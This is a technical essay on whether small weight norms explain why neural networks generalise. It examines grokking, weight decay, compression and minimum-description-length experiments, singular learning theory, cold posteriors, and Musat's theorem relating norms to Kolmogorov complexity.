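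Dziugaite and colleagues use a support vector machine to show how a norm can predict error without causing it. This classifier draws a flat boundary between two classes, and its predictions depend only on the direction of its weight vector. Training finds the shortest vector that scores every example correctly by a margin of at least 1. If the classes are far apart, a short vector is enough, so a small norm indicates an easy problem. Doubling the weights after training doubles the norm but doesn't change any predictions.

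Small changes to training can also change a norm enormously. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a 50-layer residual network on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and measured the path norm as they added training data. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and neither rose nor fell consistently. With Adam at 0.001, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was similar in all three cases. Although path norm was the best of the norms in the earlier comparison, it can't be compared across optimisers.

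### Grokking

In the experiments above, researchers stopped training soon after the networks fitted the data. If training continues for much longer, some networks suddenly begin to predict well. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this discovery in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. The network is given each number as an unrelated symbol, trains on some of the equations and is tested on the rest. When it trained on half of the division table, its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but it took close to a million steps to reach similar accuracy on the other half.

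Grokking looks like a direct test of the coding argument. An early and a late network from the same run fit the training data equally well, but the late one predicts unseen data far better. If weight decay reduces the norm in between, the late network's weights also have a shorter description under a fixed Gaussian code. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) attributes a theory of this kind to Musat, who in 2025 described grokking as weight decay minimising the norm among networks with zero training loss.

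Weight decay affects grokking. Power and colleagues compared several ways of training networks on products of permutations of five objects. Compared with most of the others, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed. Pulling the weights towards their initial values instead of zero helped slightly less. They concluded that a prior preference for weights near zero explains only part of the benefit.

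*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found no grokking when a one-layer transformer was trained on modular addition without weight decay. Too much decay can also prevent grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) varied the decay strength in a network with only 12,000 weights, trained on addition modulo 10. The network grokked in 20% of runs without decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0.

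*Omnigrok* (2022) explains this pattern by plotting loss against the weight norm. At large norms, many settings of the weights fit the training data, but most of them predict new data badly. At small norms, the network can't fit the training data. The networks that predict well lie in a shell of intermediate norms. A network that starts with large weights memorises the training data first and reaches this shell only after weight decay has shrunk its weights.

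*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) partly supports this view. It tracked 20 training runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorising and predicting. In all 14, the norm fell throughout the memorisation phase. The norm at the moment of memorisation had almost no correlation (0.06) with when the network grokked, but runs in which the norm fell faster grokked sooner.

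*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, with the other settings fixed, networks grokked at almost the same norm whatever fraction of the table they trained on. For addition-type tasks modulo 59, this norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4. But it fell from about 63 to 49 as weight decay became ten times stronger. If the norm measured the complexity of the rule being learned, it wouldn't depend on the strength of the decay.

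The coding argument applies almost literally to Miller and colleagues' linear model. They gave it two training examples and four features, only one of which was useful, and started the useful weight at 0.0005 and the others at 0.9. The training objective was the squared error plus a squared-norm penalty, which is the description length that Hinton and van Camp derived for Gaussians of fixed width. The model fitted its two examples early but predicted new ones well only much later. Without the penalty, this delayed improvement, known as grokking, didn't occur.

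### Grokking while the norm rises

Other networks grok without weight decay. One did so in Power and colleagues' million-step run on division, where they had turned decay off to emphasise how late good predictions can begin.

In some of these cases the norm even grows. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports a fully connected network that grokked modular arithmetic while its norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) found that networks trained with Adam on modular addition and subtraction also ended up predicting well, with larger norms than they started with. Grokking therefore doesn't require the norm to fall. Under a zero-centred Gaussian code with a fixed width and grid, these networks' descriptions got longer as their predictions improved.

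Good predictions reached in this way may not last. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay grokked, then later lost its ability to predict new examples. With a small amount of decay, the norm fell or levelled off. This is evidence that weight decay helps, but without decay the norm rose continuously, during both the improvement and the collapse.

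Researchers may disagree over whether grokking requires weight decay because some loss functions keep pushing the weights to grow. Without weight decay, a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy by scaling up its weights, even when its answers no longer change. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that this scaling uses up the training steps and eventually causes rounding errors that stop learning. Weight decay shrinks the weights along exactly the direction in which they are growing. On this account, weight decay lets the network keep learning, and the smaller norm is a side effect. The account also explains why some researchers saw grokking without any regularisation when they used a squared-error loss, which a network can't keep lowering by making its outputs larger.

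### Does the network become more compressible?

A small norm is only one way for a network to be simple. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured compressed file size instead. They trained one- and two-layer transformers on the four arithmetic operations modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the 12,769 equations. At many points during training, they replaced the weight matrices with lower-rank approximations, rounded the numbers to a grid, and compressed the result with bzip2. They searched for the amounts of rank reduction and rounding that gave the smallest file while changing the training loss by less than a fixed tolerance.

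The compressed size rose while the network memorised and fell when it began to predict well. Without regularisation, the size stayed high and the network never grokked. This order is what we would expect if a short description leads to good predictions, but the experiment doesn't establish which change causes the other. The compressed files were also still too large to give a non-vacuous bound on the error.

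The result depends on removing the irrelevant digits first. When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the raw weights, the file size hardly changed during training, so shrinking the weights alone didn't make the file noticeably shorter. When they rounded the weights but didn't use a low-rank approximation, they couldn't see the rise and fall in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction.

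DeMoss and colleagues explain this with the information capacity of a single weight, log(R/δ), where R is the range of values the weight can take and δ is its precision. Weight decay reduces R but doesn't change δ, so a network can still keep detailed information in the later digits of small weights. To limit precision, they added Gaussian noise to the weights during training, as Hinton and van Camp had done. Combining this noise with weight decay and a penalty on rank gave smaller files than weight decay alone.

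### Weight decay and rank

The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Few trained matrices have an exactly low rank, so DeMoss and colleagues use an effective rank. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares pᵢ and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

A matrix with 100 equal singular values has an effective rank of 100. If one singular value is far larger than the others, the effective rank is close to 1. The effective rank fell when the networks trained with weight decay grokked, but it stayed near its maximum in the networks trained without regularisation.

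A squared penalty can lower the rank for the same reason that it can remove a whole ReLU unit. Suppose a network multiplies two weight matrices A and B directly, as the attention layers of a transformer do when they compare tokens. Many pairs A and B have the same product, and the smallest possible total of their squared norms is

2 × (sum of the singular values of AB).

For a product with singular values 3 and 1, the minimum sum of the two factors' squared norms is 8, twice the sum of the singular values. Weight decay on the factors therefore acts like an absolute-value penalty on the product's singular values, and can hold the weak ones at zero. This derivation assumes a true squared-norm penalty, but DeMoss and colleagues used AdamW, so it only suggests a mechanism for their result.

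Low rank allows a much shorter description, because Alice can send two small factors, as in LoRA, instead of the whole matrix. The simple Gaussian code encodes each entry separately, so two matrices with the same squared norm and grid take the same number of bits, even if one has rank 1 and the other has full rank. Weight decay may thus make a network more compressible in a way that the length of the Gaussian code that motivated it doesn't reflect.

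### Exact networks with larger norms

The sharpest conflict between norm and code length comes from tiny networks whose weights researchers can write down exactly. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next symbol. They used artificial languages such as aⁿbⁿ (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on). For each language, they started with a network that gives the correct probability for every next symbol.

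They write each weight as a fraction and send its sign, along with the numerator and denominator in a prefix code. In a simple code of this kind, an integer with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits: k ones and a zero to give the length, then the digits. The weight 0.1, or 1/10, takes 13 bits, while the smaller weight 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes 57. The squared norm ranks them in the opposite order; with s = 0.1, the norm term is 0.72 bits for 0.1 and 0.04 bits for 0.02234. The Gaussian code would also need a much finer grid to represent 0.02234 exactly, but the norm doesn't account for the grid's precision.

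Abudy and colleagues then trained the exact networks further with Adam, with and without an L2 penalty. The last column gives the test loss relative to the best possible value.

| Language | Network | Squared norm | Weight code | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | Exact | 718.7 | 274 bits | 0.1% |
| aⁿbⁿ | Trained without a penalty | 728.9 | 5,524 bits | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿ | Trained with L2 | 707.9 | 5,610 bits | 0.3% |
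| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Exact | 1,655.8 | 599 bits | 0.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Trained without a penalty | 1,661.7 | 20,043 bits | 0.1% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Trained with L2 | 1,638.3 | 19,909 bits | 2.1% |

The L2-trained networks have smaller norms than the exact ones, but their codes are far longer and their predictions are worse. For aⁿbⁿ, the total description grows from about 1,800 to 7,100 bits, while the part for the training strings barely changes.

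The penalty was bound to move the weights away from the minimum of the data loss, because the gradient of the data loss is zero there, while the gradient of the squared norm is zero only if all the weights are zero. Even a small movement can break a network that counts. For example, a network might add 1 to a counter for every a and subtract 1 for every b. Shrinking the size of the weight for b from 1 to 0.99 lowers the norm, but after 1,000 of each letter the counter is off by 10. Such errors barely affect the test result, because the test weights strings by their probability, and strings with more than 20 a's make up less than 0.1% of the total.

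But the twentyfold difference in code length exaggerates how much information the training added. The networks trained without a penalty have codes just as long, so the extra bits come from gradient descent, which replaces simple fractions with long decimals. Alice could round away most of those digits, and digits that don't matter wouldn't add to the length of a bits-back code. Abudy and colleagues also used only one penalty strength and one random seed in these runs.

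Another of their experiments avoids the problem of long decimals. They kept each architecture fixed and used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the weights of many networks and keeps the better ones. One set of searches minimised the training loss plus the network's code length, and another minimised the training loss plus an L2 penalty. All the searches started from copies of an exact network.

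| Language | Squared norm (code / L2) | Bits for the network (code / L2) | Excess test loss (code / L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 15.0 / 4.4 | 139 / 268 | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 16.4 / 5.8 | 239 / 445 | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Matched brackets, one type | 10.0 / 5.3 | 113 / 408 | 0.1% / 1.2% |
| Matched brackets, two types | 32.1 / 29.4 | 490 / 1,426 | 0.0% / 11.2% |
| Nested sums | 34.1 / 17.7 | 635 / 1,553 | 0.1% / 5.1% |
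| Toy English | 51.0 / 19.6 | 552 / 1,704 | 0.8% / 39.3% |

In all six languages, the L2 search found a network with a smaller norm and a longer code, and in four of them that network predicted clearly worse. I find this more convincing than the gradient-descent runs because the search and starting point were the same for both objectives.

The norm and the code length sometimes agree. When the search could also add and remove units, minimising code length gave a smaller norm than the L2 search did on both bracket languages (10.0 against 24.7, and 23.5 against 36.0), because the L2 search built much larger networks. The same code-length search also cut the description of the handmade toy-English network from 870 bits to 414, but the resulting network's test loss was 2% above the optimum.

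Starting from an exact network tests whether an objective keeps a good solution, which is easier than finding one. An earlier attempt by Nur Lan and colleagues to learn the language with two types of brackets by minimising code length failed because the search couldn't find a good enough network. The fraction code also suits these languages, whose rules involve exact counting, and might suit photographs much less well. The code can't guide gradient descent, because its length jumps irregularly as a weight changes. Abudy and colleagues ran each genetic search on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though the networks take at most a few thousand bits to describe.

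## Does the saving come from small weights or from many equivalent weights?

A code for one set of weights contains more information than the receiver needs. The receiver only has to reproduce the network's predictions, and many sets of weights give the same predictions. A code for the function itself can therefore be much shorter, and its length depends on how many sets of weights compute the function as well as on how small those weights are.

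### Coding the function

Let P(f) be the total prior probability of all the weights that compute the function f. The function's code length is then −log P(f). Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, use a toy programming language to illustrate how this differs from the code length of a single setting of the weights. Every program is a bit string of the same length, say 1,000, and the computer ignores everything after the first "END" marker. All strings are equally probable, so each takes 1,000 bits, and picking the most probable string that fits the data does not favor short programs. But if a program ends after 100 bits, 2^900 strings start with it and compute the same function, so that function takes at most 100 bits.

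Alice can reach this length with bits-back coding by drawing one of the equivalent sets of weights at random, with probability proportional to the prior. The KL divergence is then exactly −ln P(f).

A layer of 1,000 different units has 1,000! equivalent orderings, all with the same squared norm. Counting them together saves 8,529 bits, or about 8.5 bits per unit. An unused unit saves far more. If a unit's only outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the network's output. With 784 inputs, s = 0.1 and t = 0.001, sending those incoming weights takes about 6,250 bits, even if they are all zero. The function code needs only the 8 bits for the outgoing zero.

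### The code length with plenty of data

The Bayesian code length of the labels is the negative logarithm of MacKay's evidence. If there is a single best setting of the d weights, Laplace's method gives a good approximation. It treats the sum of the label code length and the norm term as a parabola around its minimum, which turns the average over the prior into a Gaussian integral. The result is

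(code length of the labels at the best weights) + (squared norm)/(2s²) + ½ Σ ln(1 + n s² hᵢ) nats.

Here n is the number of examples and hᵢ is the curvature of the average loss along the i-th of d independent directions. The first term measures the fit, the second the size of the weights, and the third the precision they need. If there are enough data to determine every direction, the 1 in the last term is negligible and the term becomes

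(d/2) ln n + ½ Σ ln(s² hᵢ).

For 1,000 weights and 60,000 examples, (d/2) ln n is 7,936 bits. A thousand times as many examples would add 4,983 bits. The norm term, which was 180 or 721 bits in the earlier example, would stay the same.

Networks violate the assumption of a single best setting. Rescaling a ReLU unit moves its weights along a curve of constant loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero and its logarithm is negative infinity. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory handles such models by measuring volume instead of curvature. As ε approaches zero, the volume of weights whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is unrelated to the λ of weight decay. In an ordinary model with d parameters, the region is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so λ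 = d/2, while in a network λ is usually smaller.

A unit with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b shows why. If the best output is zero, the loss is roughly (ab)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The low-loss region is therefore a cross instead of an ellipse, and λ is ½ instead of 1.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code can describe the data with an overhead of

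λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a term that stays bounded,

compared with a code built from the true distribution. The whole number m counts the extra logarithms in the volume formula, and it is 2 for the cross. With 60,000 examples, the growing terms come to about 3 nats for the cross and 11 for two well-determined weights. The code gives each function a codeword of length −ln(volume), where the volume is the share of all allowed weights that compute nearly the same function. The theorem assumes independent examples and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly.

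The theorem measures volume with a uniform prior on a bounded region. A Gaussian density on that region lies between two positive numbers, so using it instead changes the volume by at most a fixed factor and the code length by an amount that doesn't grow with n. With enough data, a region of weights with a smaller λ therefore has the shorter code, however large its norm.

The theorem's requirement of "enough data" is demanding because the number of weights stays fixed while n grows. Suppose a network with a million weights and one output fits 60,000 examples exactly under a squared-error loss. Each example can add curvature in only one direction, so the loss has no curvature in at least 940,000 directions. More examples would constrain more directions, and λ ln n with a fixed λ doesn't describe that increase.

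The asymptotic result doesn't show that norms are irrelevant at realistic sample sizes, because the bounded norm term can still be very large. If two networks with a million weights have root mean squares of 0.05 and 0.1, their norm terms differ by 541,000 bits at s = 0.1. At 15.9 bits per unit of λ, their λ values would have to differ by more than about 34,000 to outweigh that.

### Simple is not the same as short

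A long program can have a small λ if it uses few of its symbols. Suppose a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads a program from a tape and runs it, misreads each symbol of the program with some small probability, and these probabilities are the adjustable parameters. Each symbol the program uses then adds at most ½ to λ, and unused symbols add nothing because misreading them has no effect.

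If the program still gives the right answer after misreading a particular symbol once, the loss grows no faster than r³, rather than r², and the symbol adds at most ⅓ to λ. If the symbols contribute independently, a program with 100 such symbols has a λ of at most about 33, while an ordinary program with 90 symbols can have a λ of 45. The Bayesian code can therefore favour a longer program that corrects its own errors, for example by running a calculation three times and taking a majority vote.

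For typical statistical models, a preference for simplicity is well understood as a preference for short descriptions. This link depends on regularity, meaning that different parameters must give different predictions and the loss must curve in every direction. Neural networks meet neither condition, which counts against the objection that the same account applies to them with only some caveats. However, the Turing machine isn't a neural network either, and nobody knows whether gradient descent favours solutions that correct their own errors.

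Part of the disagreement is about what "short" means. Under the theorem of Urdshals and colleagues, λ ln n is also a code length, but the code assigns short codewords to functions that many different weight settings compute, whether or not those functions have short programs.

### Measuring equivalent weights in trained networks

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether λ predicts how far one can compress a real network. They used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. At checkpoints during training, they estimated λ and rounded the weights to coarser and coarser grids until the loss rose by 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with a larger λ needed more grid values, and the relationship was close to linear over long stretches of training (R² of at least 0.98).

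The evidence is weaker than it looks from that number alone. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and in most of the models λ rises smoothly with training time, so anything else that changes steadily during training would also correlate with it. The theory predicts a straight line in bits per weight, the logarithm of the number of grid values, but the fitted lines use the number of grid values itself. Both can look straight over a narrow range. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and the estimates depend on the sampler's settings.

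We can learn little about the norm from these results, because Urdshals and colleagues chose the grid range that gave the lowest loss for each checkpoint. Halving every weight and the range together would therefore leave the number of grid values unchanged. They also added noise to the weights. When the noise was proportional to each weight, models with a larger λ mostly tolerated less of it, as expected. The pattern was less clear with noise of a fixed size, probably because the weights changed in size during training.

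Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the volume directly, because λ describes only how it shrinks in the limit. They consider a region A around the trained weights in which the network's outputs hardly change. If Alice uses bits-back coding to send weights drawn evenly from A, the net cost under a Gaussian prior of width s is

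(average squared norm in A)/(2s²) + (d/2) ln(2πs²) − ln(volume of A) nats.

Small weights shorten the first term, and a large number of equivalent weights nearby shortens the last.

For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated chance of drawing a network from the region is one in 10^360,000,000. That is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 per weight, which is more than the 32 bits per weight in an ordinary file. The estimation method tends to underestimate the region's volume, so the true description could be much shorter.

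Comparisons between networks are more useful. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one with an extra objective that rewarded mistakes on a set of held-out images. Both reached a low training loss, but the "poisoned" network predicted new images worse, and its region had a smaller prior probability. Its region had been the more probable one early in training. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the held-out images also diverged strongly from the loss on a separate validation set. The final order matches the coding argument's prediction, but the measured probability combines the norm and volume terms, so either could be responsible.

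### Drawing networks at random

Researchers can also study the prior before training by drawing random weights and recording which functions they compute. In 2019, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that simple functions turn up exponentially more often than complex ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues extended this work in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using networks that compute Boolean functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Such a function gives a yes or no for each of the 128 input combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions. The team measured each function's complexity by compressing its list of 128 answers with a Lempel–Ziv method, the kind that ordinary compression programs use.

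Their networks had ten layers and more than 13,000 weights. At 8 bits per weight, one set of weights takes over 100,000 bits, although 128 bits are enough to specify any of these functions. In 100 million random draws, the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity.

Mingard and colleagues then varied the width of the Gaussian prior. In networks with tanh units, the preference for simple functions weakened as the standard deviation (scaled differently from the s used here) rose from 1 to 8. At 8, they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, so the simplest functions have codes about 83 bits shorter. When the target function was simple, networks trained on half of the 128 inputs did much worse on the other half if they started from the wider prior.

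So small weights favour simple functions in tanh networks. In ReLU networks, the preference for simple functions barely changed with the width of the prior. Since smaller weights didn't strengthen it, it must come mainly from how many weight settings compute each function. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the preference exactly offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity rises.

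Buzaglo and colleagues prove that such a preference can lead to good predictions. Their learner, called Guess and Check, draws random networks until one classifies every training example correctly. Suppose a function f gives all the correct labels. The learner then needs about 1/P(f) draws at most, so it effectively chooses from 1/P(f) candidates, and the Occam bound applies with a code length of −ln P(f). To get an error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

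(−ln P(f) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε examples.

They then assume that a narrow "teacher" network computes f and bound P(f) for a wider "student" network. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability, and each hidden unit has a multiplier that can switch it off. The student matches the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's and the multipliers of the rest are zero. This gives

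−ln P(f) ≤ (weights in the teacher + 2 × units in the student) × ln Q,

leaving aside the teacher's biases, which fall under the second term.

Suppose the student and teacher each have 100 inputs and two hidden layers, with 1,000 units per layer in the student and 20 in the teacher, and each weight has four possible values. The bound is then about 8,900 nats, while a code for all the student's weights takes 1.5 million nats. To get the error below 10%, the learner needs about 89,000 examples instead of 15 million. Without the multipliers, the bound rises to 31,900 nats, because switching off a unit then requires setting several weights to zero.

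In this theorem every set of weights has the same prior probability, so the whole saving comes from equivalent weights and none comes from a small squared norm. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, where only the directions of the weight vectors matter. This version requires the training data to lie at least a certain distance from the teacher's decision boundaries.

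Both versions depend on a narrow teacher that makes no mistakes, and nobody has found one for real photographs. For the bound to match ResNet18's actual error on ImageNet, the teacher would need to have about 241,000 weights. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that ordinary training might fail to find such a teacher even if it exists.

Experiments conflict on whether random networks predict as well as trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, so every network of a given architecture has the same squared norm. Random guessing would take far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk from physics that estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. For their smallest architecture,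 the table shows the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training examples and the average accuracy after gradient descent.

| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Random networks that fit 600 examples do far better than the 10% that guessing would give, without any help from small weights. But gradient descent did better in every case, so the number of equivalent weights doesn't fully explain why trained networks predict well. Its advantage generally shrank as the data grew, though in one deeper network it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 MNIST examples. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the answer can depend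 on the network's shape. Random networks that fit the data predict well if they are deep enough for their width, but not if they are very wide for their depth.

### Cold posteriors

If the Gaussian prior suits real data, averaging the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability should work well. The Bayesian code uses these same averages to encode each new label, so bad predictions would make the message long.

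In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that averaging predictions over the posterior gave worse predictions than a single network trained with SGD. They tested a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a text network on film reviews. Exact averaging is impossible at this scale, so they drew approximate samples from the posterior.

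Raising the posterior to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1, made it "colder" and improved predictions. This is equivalent to counting every label 1/T times and multiplying the variance of the Gaussian prior by T. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better results, and the improvement lasted down to 0.0001. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were about 0.01 to 0.2.

Other researchers had done something similar for years by multiplying the KL divergence by a factor below one, much as Ullrich and colleagues did in their compression experiments. Wenzel and colleagues list factors from ½ down to 0.00001.

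The cause could be the sampling, the prior or the model of the labels. Wenzel and colleagues ran checks that suggested the sampling was accurate. The ordinary temperature of 1 worked best on artificial data generated from the prior, as theory predicts.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, repeated the test with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much more careful sampler that computes every gradient on the full training set and can take tens of thousands of passes over the data to produce a single sample. They ran it on 512 specialised processors, without data augmentation. Averaging at a temperature of 1 now predicted better than standard training, and cooling wasn't needed for near-optimal results.

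They conclude that the cold-posterior effect is largely an artefact of data augmentation. If a network trains on many altered copies of each image but the formula counts the image only once, the formula may understate the evidence from the data, and cooling makes up for this. But augmented images can't explain the result on film reviews. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites work on two other explanations, underfitting and dataset curation. If curators keep only images whose labels several people agree on, each label is stronger evidence than the formula allows for.

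Izmailov and colleagues' result removes much of the case against Bayesian averaging with a Gaussian prior, but it doesn't support small weights in particular. The averaged predictions changed little when they varied the prior's width, and a mixture of Gaussians or a logistic distribution worked about as well as a single Gaussian. They infer that the architecture does more than the weight prior to determine which functions are probable. Some of this insensitivity is expected for their residual network, because its normalisation layers cancel the overall scale of the weights that feed them.

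## Is the network of smallest norm the shortest program?

So far, the code Alice and Bob chose has determined which networks have short descriptions. Kolmogorov complexity comes closest to a code length that doesn't depend on that choice. In 2026, Musat proved that for one kind of network, Kolmogorov complexity determines the smallest possible weight norm.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a short program, while a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f.

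These lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. A universal machine can run any other machine's programs through an interpreter, so changing machines adds at most the interpreter's length. The added length hardly matters for a very complex function, but it can outweigh everything else when the dataset is small.

Solomonoff's prior (1964) turns program lengths into probabilities. If we feed the machine coin flips instead of a program, a particular program of length ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ) of coming up, so outputs with short programs are likely. However much data there is, the total log loss from predicting with this prior exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of that predictor's program. But no computer can run the method exactly, because no algorithm can determine which programs will finish.

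*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a small example to show why a learner needs some such preference. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range, and the learner has seen that 4, 8 and 11 map to themselves. Of the 19^16 functions that fit, exactly one in nineteen gives any particular answer for 0. For example, f(x) = x predicts 0, while x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19, fits just as well and predicts 9. Experience with earlier functions doesn't help, because the same counting applies to a whole series of learning problems.

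Most people would choose f(x) = x as the simpler function, but the cubic has the shorter program on a machine with a one-bit command for it. This is the same cheat as agreeing on the codeword 1 for a network that has memorised its labels. To rule it out, Ebtekar and colleagues give the machine access to everything the learner already knows, which they call its information vantage point. They prove that, up to a constant, a rival can beat the resulting predictor only to the extent that the rival's code contains further information about the data. A learner could select the cubic before seeing all three examples only if its code contained equivalent information. For a network fine-tuned from a pretrained model, the vantage point includes the pretrained weights.

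### Musat's theorem

An ordinary transformer applies a fixed number of layers, so it can't run a program that needs an unlimited number of steps. Musat studies looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. After each pass, the network can emit a symbol or halt, and its working memory grows by one position. Such a network can compute anything a Turing machine can. Every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed spacing δ, up to a fixed maximum size, but the layers can be any width.

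The theorem covers any p-norm with p ≥ 1, raised to the power p, which is the sum of |w|^p over all the weights. For p = 2 this is the squared norm. Among all looped transformers that compute f,

smallest sum of |w|^p ≈ δ^p × K(f) / log₂ K(f),

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The proof translates networks into programs and programs into networks.

Suppose a network's sum is S × δ^p. A non-zero weight has a size of at least δ, so it adds at least δ^p to the sum, and the network has at most S non-zero weights. To write a short program for the network, we first delete the units that have only zero weights coming in. This leaves weight matrices with at most about S rows and S columns. We then list the non-zero weights:

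- The number of non-zero entries in each row takes a few bits per weight in total.
- The column of each non-zero entry takes log₂ S bits.
- The values take at most about S bits in total, because we can write a weight of size mδ as a string of m ones, and m is never more than m^p.

Adding a fixed program that simulates looped transformers gives

K(f) ≤ S log₂ S + (a constant) × S.

So S must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f). Sending the row and column separately would take about 2 log₂ S bits per weight, and the two halves of the proof would then differ by a factor of two.

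In the other direction, we have a program of n bits and want a network with few non-zero weights that runs it. Musat stores the program in the positions of the non-zero entries in a large matrix, whose entries are all 0 or δ. This takes fewer non-zero weights than storing one bit in each. There are at least (b²/k)^k ways to place k non-zero entries in a b × b matrix, so their positions can store at least k log₂(b²/k) bits. With b = 1,000 and k = 1,000, that is 9,966 bits, or about 10 for each non-zero weight. If b is about n/(log₂ n)², each non-zero weight stores close to log₂ n bits once n is large enough, so about n/log₂ n of them are enough.

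The network then has to read its own weights. It keeps two pointers, each made of b neurons of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. The row pointer r marks the current row and the column pointer c the current column. For every row i, one hidden unit computes

ReLU(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼcⱼ + δrᵢ − δ).

This equals the current column's matrix entry in the current row and zero in every other row. Each pass reads one entry and advances the pointers. The reader needs about 11b further non-zero weights, a fraction of k that tends to zero as n grows. It writes what it reads into the working memory, where another part of the network decodes the program and runs it. That part simulates a universal machine and is the same for every program.

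### A sparse code

Almost all the non-zero weights in this construction have size δ and only mark positions. In the limit, the sum divided by δ^p is therefore the number of non-zero weights, so the value of p does not affect the theorem, even though absolute-value and squared penalties normally affect small weights very differently. The code behind the theorem is sparse, which supports Barth and von Petersenn's choice of the number of non-zero weights as the basic measure of complexity.

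The theorem depends on the fixed spacing. If weights could be arbitrarily precise, a single small weight could encode a long program in its digits, so a small norm would no longer imply a short program. Abudy and colleagues found that an L2 penalty led to smaller norms and longer codes, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because the weights in their recurrent networks varied in precision.

Because of the division by log₂ K(f), a penalty with a fixed coefficient is too lenient towards complex functions. Suppose we minimise the code length of the training data plus λ times the smallest sum of |w|^p for the function. Musat shows that this matches the ideal two-part code, which uses K(f) as the code length of the model, if

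λ ≈ δ^(−p) × log₂ C,

where C is the length in bits of the shortest total description of the data. As the tasks become more complex, the ratio of the achieved description length to C then approaches 1. Nobody knows C in advance, but only its logarithm matters. If C is a million bits, overestimating it tenfold makes λ just 17% too large. The two methods may still choose different functions, and a ratio close to 1 can hide a difference of many bits.

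For p = 2, we can work out which Gaussian code has this coefficient. Its norm term is the squared norm divided by 2s², in nats, so its width must be

s = δ/√(2 ln C).

When C is a million bits, s is 0.19δ, about a fifth of the grid spacing, which is too narrow for the simple formula for the Gaussian code. If we instead evaluate the bell curve at the grid points and rescale the values to sum to 1, zero has a probability of almost 1, and δ and −δ each have a probability of about one in a million. A zero weight then takes almost no bits, and a weight of size δ takes about 20, roughly what a sparse code needs to record its position, so a Gaussian this narrow is in effect a sparse code.

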